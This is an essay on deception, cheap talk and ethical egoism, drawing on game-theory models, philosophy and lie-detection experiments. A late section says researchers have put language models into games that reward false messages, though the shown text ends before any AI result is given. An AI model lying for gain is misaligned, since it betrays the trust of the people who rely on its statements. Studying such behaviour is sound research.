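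Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both ideas with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair wrote down what he or she intended to do in a game like the stag hunt. When the writers chose their actions after writing, they announced the cooperative choice 95 per cent of the time, and both players then made it in about 90 per cent of cases. Without messages, players made it only 29 to 40 per cent of the time, depending on the payoffs. But when the writers had to choose before writing, the messages helped much less, as Farrell had suggested.

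Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, got results closer to Aumann's prediction. In their experiment both players sent messages. They announced the cooperative choice 81 per cent of the time but made it only 42 per cent of the time. Without communication, players made it 19 per cent of the time, so messages increased cooperation even though players often did not do what they announced. The two experiments differed in their payoffs and in who could send messages, which may explain some of the difference in results.

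Charness also ran a version with the incentives of the two farmers, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Writers promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time, but only 12 per cent of those who promised kept their word. Listeners were rarely deceived, as they cooperated after only 10 per cent of the promises. A rational egoist can therefore expect others to believe his stated plan when carrying it out would clearly benefit him, which is also when he has least reason to break it.

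### Lies without deception, and deception without mistakes

Whether sellers in these examples deceive anyone depends on what deception is. Sobel's formal definitions make the question precise. Let *θ* be the true state of the world, for example that the machine is faulty. Suppose that a message *m* has the accepted meaning that the true state belongs to some set Θ₀. Then

- *m* is a lie if *θ* ∉ Θ₀
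- *m* is true if *θ* ∈ Θ₀
- *m* is the whole truth if *θ* is the only member of Θ₀.

"It is either sound or needs a small repair" is true of a sound machine, but it is not the whole truth.

Deception, by contrast, depends on the listener's beliefs. Let *μ*(*θ* | *m*) be the probability that she gives to *θ* after hearing *m*. Then *m* is deceptive if the speaker could have sent some other message *n*, after which she would have given the truth at least some probability, such that

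*μ*(· | *m*) = *w* × *μ*(· | *n*) + (1 − *w*) × *ρ*

Here *w* is at least 0 and less than 1, and *ρ* is a set of beliefs that give the truth zero probability. So *m* leaves her with a mixture of *ρ* and the beliefs that *n* would have given her.

In the town where two thirds of selfish sellers with faulty machines lie, a buyer who hears "sound" thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the machine is sound and a 40 per cent chance that it is faulty. If the seller had said "faulty", she would have been certain of the fault. When the machine is faulty, a seller who calls it sound gives her beliefs that mix 0.4 of that certainty with 0.6 of the certainty that it is sound, so *w* is 0.4 and he has deceived her. She has reasoned correctly, because 60 per cent of the machines that sellers call sound are sound, but she cannot tell whether this is one of them. Deception is possible in equilibrium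 because the speaker knows more than the listener.

A poker player with a poor hand sometimes bets heavily, and opponents who fully understand the game sometimes fold. They know that some large bets are bluffs but not which ones. The bluffer doesn't have to say anything false, since a bet has no accepted meaning the way a sentence does.

A listener who ignores a message cannot be deceived by it. If every seller says "sound" whatever the machine's condition, and buyers know this, every seller with a faulty machine lies, but the lies don't change what anyone believes. The student who lied to the dean about cheating was in a similar position, although he had something to gain from the denial itself.

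Lies can also fail to deceive people who do listen. If all the dealers in a town swapped the words "poor" and "good", and all the customers knew it, every description would be a lie by the accepted meaning of the words, but customers would learn just as much as before. Inflated letters of recommendation are a more familiar case. An employer who knows that "outstanding" means "fairly good" receives a false statement but forms an accurate belief. Sobel calls this "puffery".

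Sobel's definition of deception is broader than the everyday one. Suppose a seller could prove exactly what is wrong with a machine but says only that it is not scrap. The buyer now knows more than she did, but by Sobel's definition the seller has deceived her, because he could have brought her closer to the truth. Sobel considers an alternative definition that compares her beliefs with those she started with. He rejects it partly because a speaker could then count as deceiving someone whose beliefs he had not influenced.

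The economists Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani define deception more narrowly, as giving people false beliefs and exploiting them. They count a belief as false only if it does not fit the available information and the strategies people actually follow, so no one can be deceived in equilibrium. The dispute is mostly about words, since both sides can agree that a rational buyer will sometimes pay for a faulty machine because of what the seller told her, and that sellers cannot make her overestimate machines on average. A seller with a faulty machine cares whether she will buy that machine, so Sobel's definition is more useful for describing what he hopes to achieve.

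### Listeners who are less than fully rational

Real listeners sometimes misjudge a speaker's strategy, which gives a liar more to gain. In a 2003 model that Sobel summarises, Vincent Crawford studied statements of intention between two people whose interests are completely opposed. If both are fully rational, and each knows that the other is, such statements are worthless. Crawford added some people who follow simple rules. Some speakers always say what they will do, and others always say the opposite. Some listeners take every statement literally, and others always assume the reverse. The remaining speakers and listeners are sophisticated and choose their best response to everyone else.

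For example, suppose a dealer wants to avoid a rival who undercuts him, and the rival wants to find him. The dealer can go to the north or south market, and he tells the rival, truthfully or not, which one he has chosen. Of all dealers, 60 per cent always tell the truth, 10 per cent always lie, and 30 per cent are sophisticated. If the sophisticated dealers lie, 60 per cent of the dealers who say "north" go north. A sophisticated rival who hears "north" should therefore go north, as will the rivals who believe everything they hear. A sophisticated dealer who says "north" and goes south escapes both groups and meets only the rivals who assume the reverse of what people say. If those make up 20 per cent of rivals, he escapes 80 per cent of the time. If everyone were fully rational, he would escape half the time.

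The sophisticated rival loses to the lying dealer without having made a mistake. She knows that sophisticated dealers lie, but there are too few of them for her to gain by acting on that knowledge. The lie would stop working on her if sophisticated dealers became common. If 60 per cent of dealers were sophisticated and only 30 per cent were truthful, and the sophisticated ones still lied, most dealers who said "north" would go south, and she would do better to go south too.

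David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel modelled a different weakness, in which people know how someone behaves on average but not how that behaviour varies between situations. Sobel's summary of their example can be adapted to sales. Suppose that half of all dealers are always honest, while the other half tell the truth about a small first sale and lie about a large second one. A careful buyer would learn nothing from a truthful first sale, because every dealer tells the truth at that stage. But a buyer who knows only that the dishonest dealers tell the truth half the time will calculate that the chance of an honest dealer is now 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. If she requires 60 per cent confidence in a dealer before making a large purchase, she will now be willing to buy, although the chance that the dealer is honest is still only one half.

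People may also assume that others know what they know. In a model by the economist Kristóf Madarász, a listener can pay to check a claim, and the speaker does not know how much checking would cost her. Suppose a buyer can have machines inspected fairly cheaply. If she wrongly thinks the seller knows this, she will expect him not to risk lying, so she will have too few machines inspected and trust his claims about the rest too much. A buyer who finds inspection rather expensive, and wrongly thinks the seller knows it, will expect him to take advantage of her and will have machines inspected too often.

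An egoist who hopes to profit from such mistakes has to know which kind of person he is talking to, or at least how common each kind is. If he lies about which market is the right one, a rival who takes him literally will go to the wrong market, but a rival who assumes the opposite of what he says will go to the right one.

### When lying has a cost

Cheap-talk models leave out the guilt, fines and effort that false statements often involve. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a penalty that grows faster and faster as a claim gets further from the truth. A high enough penalty makes people more honest, but Kartik finds that a moderate one makes nearly everyone exaggerate without gaining anything by it.

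Suppose sellers grade their machines from 0 to 10. Each extra grade in the buyer's estimate brings a seller 10, and exaggerating costs him 5 times the square of the exaggeration. If we ignore the ends of the scale for now, sellers will all exaggerate by exactly one grade, and buyers will subtract one. A seller with a grade 6 machine calls it a 7, buyers correctly take it for a 6, and the lie costs him 5 and gains him nothing.

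If the seller truthfully called the machine a 6, buyers would take it for a 5, and he would lose 10 to avoid a lying cost of 5. Exaggerating by two grades instead of one would gain him another 10 but raise his lying cost from 5 to 20. So he exaggerates by one grade because buyers would misunderstand an honest statement, even though he dislikes lying and deceives no one.

The scale limits how much sellers of the best machines can exaggerate. The owner of a machine graded 9.5 would need to call it a 10.5, which the scale does not allow. In Kartik's model the best machines therefore share the highest claims, and buyers cannot tell them apart, while each worse machine gets its own claim. When lying is very costly, claims are close to the truth and very few machines share the same one. If lying costs almost nothing, nearly all sellers make the highest claims, and any information they convey is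 as vague as the owner's "poor" and "good".

Hume's knave would do well among sellers like these. If he feels no guilt and buyers take him for an ordinary seller, he can call a grade 4 machine a 9, and they will believe it is an 8. He gains 40 because buyers subtract only the exaggeration they expect from sellers with a conscience. As in the town with a share *h* of honest sellers, he profits because other people are reluctant to lie.

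Kartik shows that the presence of some credulous listeners has much the same effect as the speaker's conscience. The owner who rents out machines would not want to call a bad one perfect if the customer might believe him and run it until it broke. He would still exaggerate, but the risk of being taken literally would limit how much.

de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found some support for Kartik's account in an experiment where senders could use free messages, give up money to make their claims more convincing, or do both. Senders preferred free messages. As interests diverged, such messages tended to become less effective, and senders with the most favourable information began to give up money to back them. Of the models that de Haan and colleagues considered, the one with lying costs fitted this behaviour best.

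If lying costs come from penalties, someone has to decide what to penalise. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) compare a penalty for departing from the literal truth with a penalty for giving the listener inaccurate beliefs. These penalties have different effects because language is imperfect. Suppose a trade association requires sellers to grade machines with an official checklist. The checklist sometimes gives a good machine a low grade or a bad machine a high one, and the seller knows when this happens. A seller who reports the checklist grade tells the literal truth, even when he knows it will mislead the buyer.

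A penalty on falsehood keeps reports close to the checklist, including its errors. A penalty on deception encourages sellers to correct the errors, so buyers learn more. But it also increases exaggeration, because buyers respond more strongly to informative reports, and this tempts sellers to inflate each one slightly. Buyers expect the exaggeration and subtract it, so it does not mislead them, but it still exposes sellers to the penalty on falsehood.

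The table shows the size of these effects, calculated from Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas. It assumes that the seller knows the machine's condition exactly, that the checklist's errors vary as much as the machines' condition does, and that raising the buyer's estimate by one unit is worth 1 to the seller. One unit is the standard deviation of the machines' condition. The uncertainty column gives the share of the buyer's original uncertainty that remains after she reads the report.

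| Penalty on falsehood | Penalty on deception | Average exaggeration | Uncertainty left | Average cost to seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 50% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 28% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 9.76 | under 0.1% | 4.81 |

Without a penalty on deception, a heavier penalty on falsehood reduces exaggeration but gives buyers no new information. When deception is penalized, lowering the penalty on falsehood makes reports more informative but also wildly inflated. As the falsehood penalty approaches zero, buyers come to learn everything the seller knows, while the exaggeration and its cost grow without limit. If the falsehood penalty is exactly zero, nothing anchors the reports, and buyers can learn only from vague messages of the kind Crawford and Sobel described. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally.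 It also requires a reporting scale with no upper limit, unlike Kartik's, and real sellers facing such costs would probably refuse to report.

They recommend combining a heavy penalty on deception with a moderate one on falsehood. Under the table's assumptions, if the penalty on falsehood stays at 1 and the penalty on deception is very large, buyers would learn nearly everything, at an average cost to the seller of about 1. They also consider an extra penalty on statements that are both false and misleading, which can lower this cost further.

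If a seller in this model had to choose the rules before knowing which machines he would have to sell, he would do best with no penalties and buyers who believed nothing he said. Rational buyers' estimates are right on average whatever the penalties are, so exaggeration does not raise the average price, and the seller does not share the buyer's interest in accurate information.

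## Whether an egoist can sincerely assert egoism

A buyer might ask a self-interested seller what principle he lives by. The seller thinks that everyone has most reason to look after their own interests, and sincerity requires only that he believe what he says, so it seems he could answer her sincerely. But Brian Medlin argued in 1957 that an egoist cannot consistently give such an answer.

### Medlin's argument

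Hauptli (2013) explains in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* that Medlin was arguing against someone who believes that each person ought to pursue their own interests and has no further reason for believing it. Medlin set aside people who simply intend to look after themselves and have no view about what others should do, because he thought they were indifferent to morality and so had no moral principle to be inconsistent about. He also set aside people who recommend self-interest because they expect it to make everyone happier, whom he regarded as confused utilitarians.

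This egoist behaves oddly if he tries to convert people to egoism. Customers he persuades to care only about themselves will withhold payment whenever they can get away with it. He would do better to persuade them that honesty is sacred. A consistent egoist should therefore, apparently, preach something other than egoism.

An egoist who preaches egoism might reply that people who understood their real advantage would not harm him. Ayn Rand similarly thought that the interests of rational people do not conflict. Medlin believed that anyone who argued this way would eventually have to appeal to the general good or admit that he cared only about himself. The egoist might also say that he enjoys preaching enough to make up for the injuries it brings him. Medlin found this weak, because a doctrine that one can teach only in special circumstances looks like a private policy.

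The egoist doesn't need either reply, because this shows only that he can often expect to lose by preaching egoism. Suppose an author's book converts 1,000 strangers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing him 500. His expected loss is 500, and the royalties could easily exceed that. If he expects to lose by preaching, he can follow his principle by keeping quiet.

Medlin's other argument is about what people express when they assert egoism. He held that people assert ultimate ethical principles to express what they want and to get others to want it too. On his view, these principles neither state facts nor follow from them. This is close to emotivism, the view that "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude to stealing instead of describing it.

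Suppose an egoist tells Tom, Dick and Harry that each of them should pursue his own interests. On Medlin's view, the egoist expresses a want on behalf of each person, including himself. He wants to come out on top and does not care about the other three. He also wants Tom to come out on top and does not care about Dick, Harry or himself. The same goes for Dick and for Harry. These wants cannot all be satisfied.

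Medlin called the egoist's principle inconsistent but not contradictory. He knew that people often want incompatible things, but he thought that ultimate principles are supposed to guide conduct, and that people whose wants conflict do not know what to do.

This argument fails without Medlin's account of moral language. If "each of you ought to pursue your own interests" is a claim about what people have reason to do, an egoist can believe it and still hope that his rivals fail, as someone bidding for a painting might.

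An egoist who talks about reasons instead of morality may still face Medlin's objection, because some philosophers treat "rational" much as Medlin treats moral language. Allan Gibbard, for example, argued that to call an act rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. But his account does not give the egoist Medlin's incompatible wants, because someone can accept norms that permit everyone to compete without wanting every competitor to win.

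### The spectator and the silent egoist

John Hospers's *Baier and Medlin on ethical egoism* (1961) answered Medlin without disputing his view of language. Hospers imagined the egoist speaking to Tom, Dick, Harry and everyone else at once. If the egoist said he hoped each of them would come out on top, he would be hoping for something impossible. But he could say he hoped each of them would *try* to, as a spectator can hope that every player in a game tries to win. Hospers suggested that this egoist might enjoy a dangerous, competitive life in which nobody helps anybody else.

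Hospers admitted that this is a somewhat diluted egoism. It also works only for people with unusual tastes, because the egoist is a player as well as a spectator. Suppose four people compete for a prize of 100. If the other three make no effort, the egoist gets it all, but if everyone tries equally hard, he has one chance in four. His rivals' efforts therefore reduce his expected winnings by 75, and he has a selfish reason to welcome them only if the excitement is worth more than that to him. An egoist who just wants the prize could not sincerely express Hospers's hope.

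Any egoist can use Jesse Kalin's reply. According to *Weak Universal Egoism as a Non-ethical System* (Carlson, 1978), Kalin took egoism to mean that each person has conclusive reasons to do what is in their overall self-interest, not that it would be good or desirable for everyone to do so. Kalin's egoist therefore holds a principle that applies to everybody but does not have to value a world in which his rivals follow it. Kalin compared him to a chess player who sees that her opponent ought to check her king and sits quietly, hoping that he won't.

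Lander University's *Ethical Egoism* applies the same reply to two people who want the same job. Jack believes that Jill should pursue her own interests, but he looks after his own first and does not tell her so. A person can consistently hold a belief without mentioning it.

But an egoist cannot always keep quiet. Suppose Jill asks Jack whether she ought to apply. He believes she should, but his own interests may require him to say "no", since changing the subject may reveal as much as a frank answer would. The seller may likewise have to lie when a buyer asks whether he cares about anyone but himself. Kalin shows that an egoist can hold his principle consistently, but following it will sometimes require him to misstate what he thinks other people should do and what he believes about egoism.

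### Whether a moral principle has to be public

Some philosophers have concluded that a principle one has to hide is not a moral principle. Kurt Baier wrote that "'Esoteric morality' is a contradiction in terms", where "esoteric" means known only to a few. Carlson conceded that his earlier criticism had not conclusively shown Kalin's egoism to be irrational but argued, as his title indicates, that it was not an ethical system.

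*Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) distinguishes three versions of the demand that moral theories be public. The weakest rejects a theory that could ever require everyone to stop believing it. A stricter version rejects a theory that could ever require even some people not to believe it. The strictest comes from John Rawls, who thought that people should choose principles of justice on the assumption that everyone will know and openly acknowledge them. Egoism fails Rawls's test, since self-interested people often do better when others do not know what they are up to.

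Eggleston argues that even the weakest version is too strong. Suppose someone must either lie or do something that would make all rational beings abandon Kant's moral theory. The theory forbids the lie, so it requires the act that would leave it with no believers, and therefore fails the test. So does any theory that does not rank its own continued acceptance above everything else, including honesty and human life. Eggleston thinks a theory with those priorities would be unreasonable.

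This is a fair point against the test as he states it, but it does not help egoists much. Kant's theory fails the test only in a very far-fetched case, as Eggleston admits, whereas a self-interested seller has reason to hide his principle on most working days. If the test required only that people could openly live by a principle in ordinary circumstances, Kant's theory would probably pass and egoism would still fail.

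Eggleston's other objection would apply to that test too. Teaching a theory and concealing it are both acts, so if a theory evaluates acts by their results, it must evaluate these the same way. Insisting in advance that people must not hide the theory assumes that it is wrong about some acts. A Kantian may accept that assumption, since on one Kantian view a principle is justifiable only if one could justify it to each person face to face, and deceiving people about morality itself is an especially serious wrong. But an egoist has been given no reason to accept it.

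The dispute matters even less to someone who is asking only what is rational. Samuel Scheffler, whom Eggleston quotes, made a similar point about theories that judge acts by their consequences. If publicity is part of the definition of "morality", one can stop calling such theories moral and ask whether they are better than morality. Likewise, if the seller has most reason to hide a fault, he still has most reason to hide it even if he could never explain his reasoning to the buyer. Someone who thinks, as Christine Korsgaard does, that reasons are public by nature would disagree, but their objection would rest on a theory about reasons, not on a definition of morality.

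### Sidgwick's secret morality

Utilitarians have the same difficulty. Henry Sidgwick thought that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and that rules such as truthfulness therefore have exceptions. But if everyone knew about the exceptions, people might misuse them and weaken useful rules. Sidgwick's conclusion, which appears in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* beside a similar remark by Peter Singer, is that it may be right to do something, and recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. He added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too. (He published it in a book that anyone could buy.)

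Singer's remark is about giving to the poor. He thinks one should ask for smaller sacrifices if demanding large ones would lead people to give less.

Sidgwick's secrecy has a different purpose from the egoist's. A utilitarian wants everyone to do what produces the most happiness, and hides the exceptions only from people who would get them wrong. Sidgwick expected a community of enlightened utilitarians to accept the exceptions as valid. But the seller would have more to fear from enlightened buyers, because the better they understood egoism, the more quickly they would see when he had reason to cheat them and when they could safely cheat him.

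### Theories that it is better not to believe

The people in Sidgwick's example still believe the doctrine they hide. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers people who would be better off not believing in egoism at all.

One of Parfit's examples is a novelist called Kate, who accepts a hedonist theory of her own good. Above all, she wants her books to be as good as possible. Because of this desire, she finds her work rewarding, but she also works until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But she could bring herself to do that only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. Kate is therefore better off with a desire that sometimes leads her to act against her own interests.

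Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when people who try to achieve the aim it gives them achieve it less well as a result. He excludes cases of incompetence, such as a thief who keeps stealing because he wrongly thinks that nobody will catch him. Kate's difficulty, by contrast, would remain even if she never made a mistake about what was best for her.

Parfit denies that this refutes egoism. On the theory he examines, the most rational disposition is never to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. But the theory gives each person only one aim, that their own life go as well as possible, and being rational is not a further aim. If Kate would be worse off with the most rational disposition, it would be irrational for her to acquire it. Likewise, if believing egoism makes someone's life worse, they have an egoistic reason to believe something else. Parfit calls a theory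 *self-effacing* if it implies that people should believe a different one. He thinks it natural to hope that the best theory is not self-effacing, but sees no reason to assume that the truth is so simple.

People usually cannot drop a belief just because doing so would be useful. Eggleston points out that they have to do it indirectly, for example by joining a church or seeing a therapist. But an egoist who succeeded in giving up egoism would no longer have to lie about his principles. He could sincerely say that people should keep their promises even when doing so is against their interests.

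A theory can be unwise to announce or believe without being false, though these are easy to confuse. Suppose a climber halfway up a cliff has a one-in-five chance of falling. It may be unwise to tell her nervous partner this, or for her to believe it if that would make her hands shake, but it is still true.

Bernard Williams argued that if utilitarianism is true, it is probably better that people not believe it, and if it is false, it is certainly better that they not believe it. He concluded that it is better either way for people not to believe it. Eggleston replies that Williams uses "better" in two senses. In the first case it means that disbelief has better results, and in the second that people should not believe what is false. The same argument against egoism would have the same flaw.

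Medlin's point about creating rivals shows that egoism is often unwise to announce, and Parfit's examples show that it can be unwise to believe, but neither shows that it is false. Medlin's argument about incompatible wants counts against egoism itself, but only if he was right about moral language.

### Jane and Brian at the party

Gauthier looks for inconsistency in what egoists choose, so his argument does not depend on any view of language. In his party example, Jane wants to avoid Brian and Brian wants to see Jane, so one of them is bound to choose wrongly.

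People can choose sensibly and still be disappointed, so that is not yet a failure of reasoning. But suppose that Jane and Brian each know that the other is an egoist. If Jane decides to go, she must expect Brian to stay at home, which he would do only if he wrongly expected her to stay at home too. If she decides not to go, she must also suppose that he has misjudged her. Egoists in this position can all choose what they expect to be best only if at least one of them is mistaken about another.

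Gauthier then offers them a solution in which each leaves the decision to chance. With plausible values for the four outcomes, Jane should go with probability 2/7 and Brian with probability 3/5. Each is then indifferent between going and staying, so neither has any reason to change. At this stage, Gauthier judges the charge of inconsistency "not proven".

This solution also shows that an egoist who has to hide his next move can sometimes be open about his policy. If Jane tells Brian that she is going and he believes her, he will go too, and she will want to stay at home. If he believes she is staying at home, he will stay away, and she will want to go. So she has a reason to depart from any definite plan that he believes. But she can safely tell him that she will go with a probability of 2/7, as long as he does not learn the result of the draw.

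Gauthier revives the charge with a game for three players, who each show heads or tails without communicating. If all three show heads, they win $1 each, and no player could gain by changing alone. But if the third player shows heads, the other two could both show tails and win $1.50 each, leaving her with nothing. If she foresees this, she will show tails too and keep her dollar. The other two would then do better to show heads, so she should return to heads, and the reasoning starts again. Gauthier concludes that if egoists should coordinate whenever they would all gain by it, no egoistic principle can give consistent guidance in every situation. An egoist could question that condition, since the two players cannot make an agreement. Gauthier himself warns against drawing too firm a conclusion.

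Being self-defeating is a different fault. Egoism gives the two farmers who harvest alone clear guidance not to help each other, and both end up poorer. Gauthier accepts that it's not enough to show that egoists do badly as a group. To give an individual egoist a reason to change, he has to show that their own egoism makes them worse off. He tried to do that with the example of the retiring farmer who cannot make a believable promise.

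### What an egoist's denial is worth

An egoist can therefore believe egoism and sincerely assert it, but he will often do better to deny it, which makes it hard for others to tell whether he is an egoist.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a dealer is an egoist, and asks him whether he is one. Suppose also that egoists deny it 95 per cent of the time, and other people 99 per cent of the time. A denial should then lower her estimate only to about 19 per cent. If egoists denied it as often as everyone else, she would learn nothing from the denial, just as she learns nothing from the word "sound" when every seller uses it for every machine.

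With the same figures, an admission should raise her estimate to about 56 per cent, because egoists make one five times as often as other people. But a competent egoist would not admit to egoism if it cost him a sale, so an admission that loses the dealer money is some evidence that he is not an egoist, or not a competent one. People who make such admissions may be joking, arguing for a philosophical theory they do not live by, or valuing candour more than the money. If egoists admit to egoism only 0.5 per cent of the time, and other people say they are egoists 1 per cent of the time, an admission should lower her estimate from 20 to about 11 per cent.

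Admitting to egoism is much better evidence of it when the admission benefits egoists but not other people. Suppose a negotiator can gain 30 by saying he cares only about his own profit, because the other side will then take his threats more seriously. If most people would give up 50 to avoid looking selfish, and egoists don't mind, only egoists will say it. But if most people would give up only 20, nearly everyone will say it, and the other side will learn very little from it. An egoist might also be embarrassed about looking selfish, in which case he may keep quiet along with everyone else.

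The buyer could learn more from what the dealer says when he has nothing to gain or lose by it, perhaps in an old letter to his brother. If egoists admit to egoism in 40 per cent of such letters and other people do so in 2 per cent, finding an admission should raise her estimate of the probability that he is an egoist from 20 to 83 per cent. She would have to be sure, though, that he did not expect a customer to read the letter.

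The buyer might not learn how the dealer came to hold his principles, even if he sincerely denies being an egoist. If he gave up egoism because it was bad for business, he can truthfully say that he now cares about keeping his word. To buy a machine from him, she needs to know whether the change has lasted, but a dealer who only pretended to change will also tell her that it has.

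## What people and language models do when a lie pays

A buyer who can't rely on what a dealer says about his principles may judge him by his face and voice instead. Gauthier's argument for becoming sincere applies only to people who are translucent, meaning that others can read them fairly well, while Hume's knave depends on being hard to read. Psychologists have measured how well people spot liars, and economists have measured how often people lie when nobody can catch them. More recently, researchers have put language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, into games that reward false messages.

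### Spotting a lie

In a typical lie-detection experiment, some volunteers tell the truth, others lie, and untrained strangers judge which is which without a lie detector. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They accepted 61 per cent of the true statements but caught only 47 per cent of the lies.

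A buyer's feeling that a seller is lying is therefore weak evidence. If she already thought there was a 50 per cent chance that he was lying, the feeling should raise her estimate to about 55 per cent. If she started at 10 per cent, it should raise her estimate to about 12.

Finding a better judge doesn't seem to help much. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo looked at individual judges. The best was right about 75 per cent of the time, no better than the luckiest guesser among so many people would have done, and experienced judges did no better than novices. Questioning the suspect in person isn't enough either. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, 22 interviewers who did this recognised 71 per cent of the innocent suspects but only 40 per cent of the guilty ones.

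Speakers differ much more in how easy they are to read than judges do in how well they read them. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* measured the consistency of both on a scale where 1 is perfect. Judges' skill scored only 0.15, so a judge who did well with some speakers was hardly more likely to do well with others. Speakers' readability scored 0.94. Judges were right about the least readable speaker 19 per cent of the time and about the most readable one 70 per cent of the time. Gauthier's advice may therefore suit some sellers better than others, depending on their faces and voices.

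Judges might do badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give only faint ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests both explanations in four meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of earlier studies. The results mostly support the second explanation, since people seldom rely on the wrong signs but the signs are faint. If so, training buyers would not make sellers much more translucent.

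This evidence may overstate how easily people could detect an egoist's lies. Experimenters arranged for the speakers to lie, whereas an egoist can choose to tell only the lies he tells well. But Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they have a motive to be believed. A seller who stands to make a large profit might therefore be less convincing, even if he is telling the truth.

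The judges also knew that they were looking for lies, and usually half of what they heard was false. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind, starting from truth-default theory, according to which people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. If that theory is right, ordinary buyers probably believe a larger share of lies than the judges, who believed 53 per cent. But buyers, unlike the judges, can check what they are told, for example by ringing a mechanic. We can therefore learn something from the experiments about *b*, the chance that the buyer believes a lie, but almost nothing about *d*, the chance that someone finds out later.

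### Predicting who will cheat

The retiring farmer's neighbour has the slightly different task of judging in advance whether he will keep his promise. The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published the best-known test of this ability, *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, in 1993.

Ninety-nine students talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could promise whatever they liked, but nothing forced them to keep their promises. The game has the same structure as the two farmers' harvest. If both players cooperated, they earned $2 each, and if both defected, they earned $1 each. If only one defected, that player earned $3 and the other earned nothing. Before learning the results, the students predicted what each of the other two would do.

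The students cooperated in 74 per cent of their decisions and defected in the other 26 per cent. Their predictions of cooperation were right 81 per cent of the time and their predictions of defection 57 per cent of the time, so they did better than chance.

*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar experiments and combines them with the original and two earlier replications. It measures accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that people predict cooperation from someone who will cooperate, divided by the odds that they predict it from someone who will defect. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are no better than chance. One of the three new experiments showed no sign of accuracy (0.90), while the other two gave ratios of 2.19 and 4.00. The combined ratio for all six studies was 2.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

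People seem to be worse at predicting defection when they don't know what they are looking for. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three and only then told them about the game. The students' predictions about one another were no better than chance. Crossing the arms, leaning back and touching the face or hands did not predict defection either, although an earlier experiment had suggested they would.

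The neighbour at least knows what she is looking for. Announced games are the better test of Gauthier's claim, because players who plan to defect have a reason to hide it and the other players have a reason to find out.

### Whether people are translucent enough

Intentions seem to be translucent in Gauthier's sense, since predictions in announced games are better than chance. But his argument also requires constrained maximisers to recognise each other sufficiently more often than they are exploited by straightforward maximisers.

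The payoffs in the 1993 experiment match the farmers' exactly when both are put on the scale from 0 to 1. The reported percentages imply that students expected cooperation from 89 per cent of those who went on to cooperate, and from 60 per cent of those who went on to defect. If we treat the cooperators as constrained maximisers and the defectors as straightforward ones, *q* is 0.60 and *p* is at most 0.89, so *p*/*q* is at most 1.5. With these payoffs, constrained maximisers do better only if the ratio is above 2, however common they are, so straightforward ones would do better in a population that predicted behaviour as accurately as these students did.

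The pooled odds ratio gives a gloomier answer. Let *a* be the chance that a constrained maximiser trusts another, and *R* the odds ratio. If the two judge each other independently, *p* is *a*², and the definition of *R* makes *q* equal to *a*/[*a* + *R*(1 − *a*)]. Dividing one by the other gives

*p*/*q* = *Ra* − (*R* − 1)*a*²

People can change *a* by choosing how trusting to be, but there is a limit to what this can achieve for each value of *R*.

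| Odds ratio (*R*) | Highest possible *p*/*q* |
|---|---|
| 2.19 (six studies pooled) | 1.01 |
| 3.57 (top of the confidence interval) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 (implied by the 1993 percentages) | 1.68 |
| 10.9 | 3 |

If half the population were constrained, the farmers would need a ratio of 3. People who get on well may tend to trust each other, which would raise *p* somewhat, but not nearly enough to close this gap.

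The result depends on the size of the gain. If help added 200 to a harvest instead of 40, and half the population were constrained, *p*/*q* would only have to exceed 1.22. The 1993 students, with a *p* of about 0.79 if they judged independently, would meet that threshold, but people with the pooled accuracy still would not.

These were also mostly strangers, whereas the two farmers may have known each other for twenty years. The evidence on acquaintances is thin and contradictory. In data that Sparks and colleagues reanalysed from one earlier study, the few participants who already knew each other predicted perfectly. In one of their own experiments, acquaintances were right 70 per cent of the time, below the 74.5 per cent expected by chance. Some of the cooperators would probably have cooperated with anybody, so they weren't constrained maximisers. Few of the defectors can have had much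 practice, and a seasoned egoist might be harder to read, which would make *q* larger still.

### People who could lie for money

Economic theory assumes that people are self-interested and will lie for material advantage, as Sobel notes in *What are the Costs of Lies?* Uri Gneezy tested this assumption in *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005). In his game, a sender knows how two options would divide some money between himself and a receiver. He tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn her more. She then chooses one, knowing nothing else about the payoffs. Gneezy varied how much a successful lie would earn the sender and cost the receiver, using 75 pairs of students for each version. He also had other students choose between the same options without sending a message, so they could take the larger share without lying.

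| Liar's gain | Listener's loss | Senders who lied | Took the larger share when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

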